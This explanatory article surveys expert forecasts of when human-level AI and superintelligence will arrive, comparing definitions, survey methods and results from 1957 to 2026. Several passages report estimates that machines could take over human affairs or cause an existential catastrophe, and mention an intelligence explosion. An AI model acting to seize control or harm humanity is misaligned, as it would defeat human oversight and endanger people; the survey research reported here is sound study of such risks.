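# Expert disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive and how superintelligence will turn out: surveys, conference statements and proposals for legal reform

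## What exactly are experts asked to predict?

Researchers and forecasters have long tried to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people at every kind of work, and whether the systems that follow will help or harm humanity. Their views, recorded in surveys, forecasting panels and open letters, differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives answers collected in April and May 2026 from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI specialists. Assuming that AI able to outperform about nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050. The AI Futures Project also publishes forecasts of AI progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able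 to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Some of this gap exists because the two forecasts were made months apart. In between, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and Lifland and colleagues name that estimate as the largest single influence on their forecast. The definitions explain less of the gap than one might expect, because Lifland and colleagues set a higher bar than LEAP, AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and still expect it sooner. However, LEAP's experts were forecasting a commercial product that most of the panel would agree to call human-level.

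### Definitions of human-level and superhuman AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), asking each respondent one of two questions. Some estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when full automation of labour (FAOL) would arrive, the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups had to ignore any part of the work where being human is an advantage in its own right, such as sitting on a jury.

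In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), HLMI instead stood for "human-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that together perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that match a typical human worker in most professions. These definitions are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, at one point attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to a result from ESPAI, whose respondents were asked about machines that could do every task.

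Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but broadly it means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and they list several rival definitions. One of these, from a group led by Dan Hendrycks, compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, including reasoning, memory and perception. On that measure OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, whereas one of the four conditions in the AGI question on the forecasting website Metaculus concerns robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus definition as too strict, because robots lag behind other AI, and too lax, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long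 projects or produce new scientific ideas.

Superintelligence is a later milestone, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". A question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes machine intelligence vastly better than humans at all professions, and defines "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. Read literally, this definition would include a machine with only ordinary human skill if it cost almost nothing to run.

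Surgery, one of four occupations that AI Impacts asked about by name, shows how much these definitions can differ. Suppose an AI system reads scans, decides whether to operate and plans the procedure better than any living surgeon, but no robot can yet cut and stitch. The system could still count as AGI in LEAP's sense, which excludes mainly physical occupations, and even as superintelligent in the AI Futures Project's sense. HLMI and FAOL would not have been reached, because there would still be at least one task and one occupation that machines could not take over. A robot that operated flawlessly but cost twice as much as a surgical team would not change this, since both definitions require machines to be cheaper as well as better. Once the robot cost less than the team, surgery would no longer prevent either from being reached, even if no hospital ever bought the robot.

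| Term | Whose definition | What machines must do | Must they be able to operate on a patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| HLMI | *Forecasting AI Progress* | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | Not necessarily: operating could fall in the remaining 10% |
| FAOL | Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
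| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | Nearly all non-physical work, better than most professionals and at a tolerable cost | No |
| Superintelligence | AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks, much better than the best humans | No |
| Superintelligence | AI Impacts | All professions, vastly better or vastly cheaper | Yes |

### Feasibility and adoption

A robot surgeon that nobody has bought still counts because AI Impacts told its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For questions about single tasks, such as folding laundry, it defined a feasible system as one that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build in less than a year if it chose to. Licences, insurance, hospital budgets and patients' trust don't affect feasibility, though they greatly affect whether surgeons keep their jobs.

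Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, companies build it into widely used products, and its effects show up in productivity, employment or national security. These stages can be far apart. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Widespread use can also come quickly, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

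Experts are also asked to predict how widely AI will be used. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the first results from LEAP, in which the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030. This forecast is about what employers and workers will do, so it could prove far too high even if the technology advanced as quickly as expected.

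Even careful readers can confuse feasibility with adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the question told respondents to disregard it. Some respondents may have made the same mistake. ESPAI's forecasts for FAOL are about 70 years later than those for HLMI, which is odd, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. In the preprint of their paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that when people read about occupations, they may have pictured adoption or thought of physical work for the first time. They say they do not know the cause.

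### Reading a probability forecast

The best-known forecast from ESPAI gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, if science continues without major disruption. This does not mean that HLMI is predicted to arrive in 2047, and arrival in 2035 or 2080 would not refute the forecast. The same forecast, made in 2023, gave a 10% chance by 2027.

No single respondent need have given that date. Each of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's three points, using a standard family of curves known as gamma distributions. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI exists by year t, and so on up to Fₙ(t), the aggregate forecast is the plain average:

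F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The year 2047 is where this averaged curve crosses 50%.

Other studies instead report a median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. Quartiles are the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way along. The same terms also describe one person's forecast. The median is then the year by which that person sees a 50% chance of the event, and the quartiles are the years for 25% and 75%. The typical forecast for AGI among LEAP's experts had a median of 2050 and quartiles of 2039 and 2065.

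The LEAP panel gave these years on the assumption that AGI would arrive before 2100. Its median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Someone who gave the median answer to both questions would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and would reach 50% only some years later. LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 are not directly comparable, because the surveys asked about different events and structured their questions differently.

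A wide range of years can also reflect either each expert's own uncertainty or disagreement between experts. Suppose ten researchers each see a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, while in another group of ten, five are certain it will come before 2047 and five are certain it will not. The average forecast for 2047 is 50% in both groups, but only the second group disagrees, and half of its members must be wrong. Real data contain both uncertainty and disagreement. When LEAP asked experts in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical questions, by 2040, a quarter gave a likelihood of 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues. That spread is disagreement between experts, which each forecaster's own uncertainty can't explain.

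Graphs of survey results often show another range, the confidence interval, which reflects how precisely a sample estimates the average view. ESPAI's interval narrowed between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues warn that this was because more people took part, and that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

### Surveys, panels, interviews and statements

A one-off survey shows the range of opinion in a group at one time. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the few loud voices in public debate represent the field. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the same team says the answers are valuable for what they show about current perceptions of risk, not as predictions. Survey results also depend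 on who replies. ESPAI's organisers reached 18,459 working email addresses in 2023 and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. If the other 85% hold different views, the averages are off by an unknown amount.

Only 45 of about 740 respondents to the 2022 ESPAI had also answered in 2016, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. A change in the average answer between surveys may therefore mean that researchers changed their minds, or that different researchers responded.

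A panel such as LEAP removes that doubt by surveying the same people again. In both 2025 and 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters rated, on a ten-level scale, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The average rose slightly, but 15% of the participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Only a panel can show these individual changes. LEAP's weakness is that its organisers chose the 339 original experts, so the panel's median may not match that of AI researchers at large.

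Interview studies include fewer people than surveys but let them explain their answers. They can reveal the assumptions behind a predicted date, or show that two people who chose the same answer had different events in mind. With a few dozen participants, they provide little evidence of how common a view is.

A signed statement records agreement with a text. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The count shows that some people inside the companies are concerned, but it doesn't show how many colleagues read the text and declined to sign, and it includes no probabilities. The comments beside the names also differ considerably. Shengjia Zhao wrote that the laboratories are very close to AI that exceeds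 the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, while Laura Weidinger began her comment with "if it's true" that AI will matter as much as electricity.

### The people who answer

Published AI researchers know the technology firsthand, and surveys can reach thousands of them across many specialities. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Someone who has spent ten years improving one type of algorithm may have no particular insight into the field as a whole.

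Staff at the leading laboratories see new systems months before anyone else. They also have careers, and often money, tied to the success of those systems. 80,000 Hours points out that company leaders in particular have an incentive to talk up their work when they raise funds, but it does not dismiss their forecasts.

AI safety specialists study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Most of them entered the field because they already took the danger seriously, so their average estimate of risk is hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues noted in the preprint that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities of disaster. Thinking about the risk may have raised their estimates, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

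A survey's result can depend on which specialists respond. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) finds that only 29 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI, a subject that attracts researchers who think it worth pursuing.

Superforecasters are people who predicted accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly about political and economic events a year or so ahead. They have practice in weighing evidence and expressing doubt in numbers. It is uncertain whether this skill carries over to a technology without precedent. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than the AI experts had.

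Legal scholars mostly suppose that AI can do a person's work and ask who should pay when it causes damage, whether it could own property or sign a contract, and what a government may forbid. They seldom predict when human-level AI will arrive. Their proposals can be sound whether it comes in 2028 or 2050, although the date determines how long legislators have to act.

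## What did experts expect before the large surveys began?

The earliest known survey to ask when machines would match people dates from 1972. For the 1950s and 1960s there are only individual predictions, mostly by a few founders of the field, and later writers have often repeated them out of context. For Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these predictions to the original texts. He concluded that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how bold some of the best-known forecasts were.

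### Individual predictions, 1957 to 1970

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on behalf of himself and Allen Newell. The talk was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also expected computers to write music that critics would accept as having aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), the chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

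In the same talk, Simon made a much broader prediction, that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no year, but Muehlhauser thinks he probably meant the next few decades, given the ten-year predictions he made alongside this one.

In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This line is often quoted alone as a failed forecast of human-level AI, but Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including manual work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. He was distinguishing what machines could do from what it would pay to have them do, so it is unclear whether he was predicting anything like HLMI, which also requires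 machines to be cheaper than people at every task. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the essay's picture of how people and machines would divide work has held up remarkably well. The claim about capability was wrong, since no machine in 1980 could do more than a small part of human work.

The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in stating how unsure he was. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. This assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Good expected such a machine to design a better one and set off an explosion of progress, an early version of what is now called an intelligence explosion. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1970 he expected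 an "ultraintelligent machine", one far beyond any person in every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 guess.

Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, was vaguer. In 1961 Minsky, who was then 33 and lived until 2016, said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

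In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life*, Darrach (1970) quoted a far more extreme forecast from Minsky, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Darrach added that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark. Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described abilities that the robot didn't have. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

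Minsky's actual expectations in 1970 are harder to establish. He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. However, the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, after the early optimism had failed.

Other experts at the time were sceptical. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines outsmarting people was a long way off, if it ever arose. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, said he was "not at all converted" after hearing McCarthy and Minsky argue for faster progress at a 1961 panel. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of AI in 1965, which Muehlhauser considers largely correct. Most early papers on AI contained no view on the pace of progress, so the surviving predictions may come disproportionately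 from optimists, who had more reason to write them down.

After about 1973 few researchers discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s, but the excitement was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. A later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three made between 1971 and 1992.

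### Four polls, 1972 to 2011

Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, ran the first poll. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, shows from archives that he used his questionnaire at a meeting of ten researchers on Lake Como in June 1972, and also sent it to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. It asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". In the results, published in 1973, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years. No such system existed in 1992, 20 years after the meeting, or in 2022, 50 years after it.

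Muehlhauser took these percentages from a table that other researchers published in 1973. Müller and Bostrom read different figures off Michie's graph. Theirs add up to only 62% and are probably numbers of people, not percentages. If 60 people answered the question, for example, the 19 and 25 they list for the two later periods would be 32% and 42%, which match the table.

Michie's respondents were much more cautious than the famous predictions suggest. Two years after *Life* reported that 15 years was a common estimate, nearly three quarters of them expected human-level AI to take more than 20. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that respondents to later surveys typically expected a shorter wait. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called it negligible, most of the rest called it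 substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

Muehlhauser knows of no further survey until 2005. In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the summer workshop there that gave the field its name. Participants included every surviving member of the 1956 workshop, other prominent researchers, graduate students with military research funding, and a few theorists. They answered multiple-choice questions using wireless voting devices. Asked when machines would first be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence", 50 of the 123 voters said in more than fifty years and another 50 said never. Only nine expected it within 25 years.

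The wording of that question echoes the founding proposal of 1955, which conjectured that a machine could be made to simulate every feature of intelligence. Two fifths of the voters at the anniversary apparently thought this would never happen. But half of the 89 people who voted on a related question thought that science already understood the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought by machine, or would within 50 years. Perhaps they expected a long delay between understanding the brain and building the machine, but the answers are hard to compare because different numbers of people voted on each question.

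The next two polls were of people with a particular interest in human-level AI. In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned participants at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence. They received 21 replies, on paper and with names attached, and nobody recorded how many people had declined. The respondents gave AI an even chance of passing a third-grade exam (for nine-year-olds) by 2030, passing the Turing test (being taken for a person in conversation) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

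Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled attendees of the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011 and received 35 anonymous replies, a response rate of 41%. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "human-level machine intelligence", assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050. Many of the respondents had also been at AGI-09, so the later date is probably due in part to the different question.

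### Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13

Until ESPAI began in 2016, the fullest evidence came from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom sent the same short questionnaire to about 549 people in four groups between late 2012 and spring 2013, and 170 replied. Some respondents belonged to more than one group, and their answers counted once in each.

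The first group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many were critical of large claims about progress. The second group had attended two conferences on AGI and its impacts at Oxford in December 2012, and mostly did technical work aimed at general intelligence. The third group were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth were the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

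Müller and Bostrom also used the term HLMI, but for machines that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is a much lower bar than ESPAI's, since the machines could fail at some professions and cost more than people. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, if science continued without major disruption. They then estimated the chance of superintelligence within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI, and divided 100% between five possible outcomes for humanity. The table shows medians for the dates and the chances of superintelligence, and averages for the outcomes.

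| Group | Replies | Year for 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 2 and 30 years of HLMI | Bad or extremely bad outcome | Extremely bad outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023, 2048, 2080 | 10%, 60% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022, 2040, 2065 | 15%, 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020, 2050, 2093 | 5%, 55% | 19% | 6% |
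| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024, 2050, 2070 | 5%, 50% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of about 549 (31%) | 2022, 2040, 2075 | 10%, 75% | 31% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom summarise the replies as giving HLMI an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The overall median of 2040 is early largely because of the AGI group, which supplied 42% of the replies. The medians for the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050.

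Respondents could also answer "never". Seven did so for the 50% chance and 28, or one in six, for the 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out, so 2075 is the median among respondents who named a year. Counting the "never" answers as very late dates would probably make it later. The means are much later than the medians, at 2081 for a 50% chance and 2183 for 90%, because a few respondents chose very distant years.

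The questionnaire described superintelligence as machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. Few respondents expected such machines almost immediately after HLMI, but most thought they would probably arrive within a generation of it. On average, respondents gave a 24% chance that the outcome would be extremely good, 28% that it would be good on balance, 17% more or less neutral, 13% bad on balance and 18% extremely bad, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe.

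Müller and Bostrom present this split as the expected impact of superintelligence, and their conclusion gives a 31% chance that the move to superintelligence will turn out badly. But the question asked respondents to assume only that HLMI would exist at some point, and to judge its overall long-run effect. Someone who doubted that superintelligence would ever follow could have answered with much less powerful machines in mind. The 31% is therefore weaker evidence about superintelligence than it appears. Müller and Bostrom also stress that they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to make well-founded predictions.

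### Is human-level AI always about 20 years away?

According to an old joke, AI is always 20 years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this claim on a database of predictions made since 1950. Of its 257 entries, 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint for a range and the median expert's answer for a survey, so a poll of dozens of people counted as one prediction.

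Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant, while leaving little chance that the prediction will be proved wrong during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They also tested and rejected the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it might save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the predictor's expected death.

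Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that expert forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, rested on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was reached, and took the label "expert authority" to mean that the predictor was an expert. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date could therefore count as a non-expert. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

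Armstrong then compared how often four groups predicted dates in a slightly wider range, 10 to 25 years ahead. AGI researchers did so in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. He warned that the data were very sparse, but still saw a tendency towards these dates in every group except the last. The tendency was slight among the other AI researchers, since 23% of their predictions were for more than 75 years ahead.

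The database also drew on a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser examined a cleaned-up version with 65 predictions and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The collectors worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute), which had ties to that circle of futurists. MIRI has acknowledged that the predictions are probably biased, because people who thought AI was imminent had more reason to make public predictions.

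People who volunteer a date in public may tend to say "about 20 years", but researchers who answered questionnaires did not. Most of Michie's respondents expected to wait more than 20 years for human-level AI, and most voters at AI@50 expected to wait more than 50. The median estimate at the Winter Intelligence Conference was 39 years, and the medians in Müller and Bostrom's groups were between 27 and 38 years.

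### Did conference polls select believers?

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* notes that several early polls drew on people who work on AGI or think about it a lot. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) says that most of these polls surveyed either mainly people who were not AI scientists or mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI.

Comparing AI@50 with AGI-09 suggests that this mattered. At AI@50, a general AI conference, four in five voters put full simulation of human intelligence more than 50 years away or ruled it out. Three years later, the AGI audience at AGI-09 gave an even chance of Nobel-level research by AI within 36 years. However, the two audiences answered different questions. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence might include emotion or consciousness, and a machine could do excellent research without either.

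Müller and Bostrom's survey is a better test, because all four of its groups answered the same questions. The AGI group's median date for HLMI was only ten years earlier than that of the most cited authors. The two groups differed much more about what would happen next. Typical AGI respondents saw a 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, against 50% among the most cited authors, and their average estimate of an existential catastrophe was three times as high. Belief in AGI can't fully explain the higher estimates of harm, because the philosophy and theory group, which included many critics of AI, gave almost the same total for bad outcomes as the AGI group. Both of these groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and people already interested in the risks may have been more likely to come.

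Non-response is a separate problem, and 71 of the 100 most cited authors did not reply at first. Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If other sceptics declined for the same reasons, the published dates are too early. Müller and Bostrom chose 28 non-respondents at random from the conference and most cited groups and pressed them by email to answer, and three did. The two from the most cited group gave earlier dates than their colleagues' median, not the later dates one would expect if sceptics had stayed away. But the other 25 still did not reply, and they may well have been the ones who agreed with Dreyfus.

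## When do published AI researchers expect human-level AI?

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces results from the newest ESPAI, conducted in 2024. Its headline describes respondents' expectations for advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement gives no dates for HLMI or FAOL. The usually quoted dates, including a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, come from the previous survey, in October 2023. That survey's aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116.

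Grace and colleagues published these dates in a journal in October 2025 but collected no new answers for the article. The respondents had answered before AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. Other forecasts changed a lot before the article came out. The median date for AGI on Metaculus, for example, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

### Who answered, and what they saw

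AI researchers publish much of their best work at a few large annual conferences, which review papers before accepting them. For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at two of these, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it contacted only a random half of the previous year's authors, because another survey was using the other half. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before at either conference, at three others (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI), or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

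The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, published in October 2025, describes the 2016 rate as somewhat higher. Before the main 2023 survey, the organisers tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers then offered everyone $50. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to give people with strong views about risk less reason to accept or refuse.

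In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest.

Each respondent received only some of the questions, chosen at random, which kept the survey short while covering many topics. In 2023, for example, each respondent estimated dates for only four of 39 narrow tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates. Half of the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be reached within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The format has a large effect on the dates, but AI Impacts used both formats in every survey, so the surveys can still be compared.

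Individual questions have few answers because only a small, random selection of respondents saw each one. Some critics concluded from the small numbers that many people had skipped the questions, but AI Impacts explains that an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Because the selection was random, those people should resemble the respondents as a whole.

### The dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023

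| Survey | Respondents | Answers on HLMI | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | Answers on FAOL | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 97 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 202 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 2016 counts include unusable answers. Grace and colleagues give two dates for a 50% chance of FAOL in that survey, 2136 in their text and 2138 in the comparison that the table follows.

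Some sources give the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059 instead of 2060. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts' first summary of the results, used the earlier date. Both versions put the wait at 37 years, so the difference is probably due to rounding. Adding 37 to 2022 gives 2059, but the survey took place in the middle of the year, so a wait of slightly more than 37 years would end around the start of 2060.

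Between 2016 and 2022 the 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year, so the expected wait fell from about 45 years to 37. If the wait had stayed the same, the date would have slipped to 2067. The 10% date did slip, from 2025 to 2029, so respondents in 2022 gave less weight to a very early arrival than those in 2016, even though six years had passed. In the 2023 survey the 50% date was 13 years earlier than in 2022, a wait of 24 years.

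The FAOL dates changed much more between surveys, moving 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. Few people answered this question in the first two surveys, and the forecast probability of FAOL rises so slowly that small changes in opinion can move the date by years. In the 2023 aggregate forecast, the probability takes 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, an average of about half a percentage point a year. If respondents had given probabilities five points lower on average, the 50% date would have been ten or more years later. The same change would have moved the HLMI date by only two or three years, because the HLMI forecast rises from 10% to 50% in 20 years.

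In a separate set of questions, respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest and said how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues projected the rate of progress implied by each answer forward, and the median area reached human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for FAOL. It supports the earlier date only roughly, because machines could match people in most research areas and still fail at many tasks. The projection also assumed steady progress, although 60% of respondents said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time there and only 17% said the first half.

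### Disagreement between respondents

The aggregate date hides very wide disagreement. In 2022, nearly every combination of year and probability roughly matched some respondent's view. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which examines other ways of processing the survey data, recommends always showing the range of individual responses. Of the changes it considers, it rates only this one as a certain or nearly certain improvement.

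Many researchers may not realise how much their colleagues disagree. In 2023, 671 respondents said how much their view of when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Given the spread of forecasts, some of the 44% must have been mistaken about what a typical researcher thinks, or counted large differences as "not much".

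The clearest known difference is between regions. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and Grace and colleagues found a gap between Asia and North America in all three surveys. Experience seems to matter less. Neither time in the field nor number of citations significantly affected HLMI forecasts, but these comparisons split around 200 people into four groups, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

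### Single tasks and occupations

For 33 of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do the task within ten years. Respondents thought that by 2028 AI would probably be able to build a payment-handling website from a specification and to fine-tune a language model (train it further to improve its performance) without human help.

The six tasks they expected to take longer were mostly in science and mathematics:

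- working out the equations that govern a virtual world
- replicating a published machine-learning study
- carrying out a new study and writing a paper good enough for a leading conference
- proving new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal
- solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house

Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems.

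Before answering the FAOL question, the people who received it gave dates for four occupations. The aggregate forecast put retail salespeople and truck drivers before HLMI, and surgeons and then AI researchers after it. The answers about surgeons and AI researchers show the same unexplained delay as those about FAOL.

The late date given for automating AI researchers' work matters for arguments about an intelligence explosion, which usually assume that AI takes over AI research early and that the resulting systems then quickly learn to do everything else. The typical ESPAI respondent seems to have expected AI research to be one of the last jobs automated. Respondents also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by life, physical and social science with 77. Researchers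 know better than most people what their own work involves, but they may also see its difficulties more easily than those of other jobs, such as truck driving.

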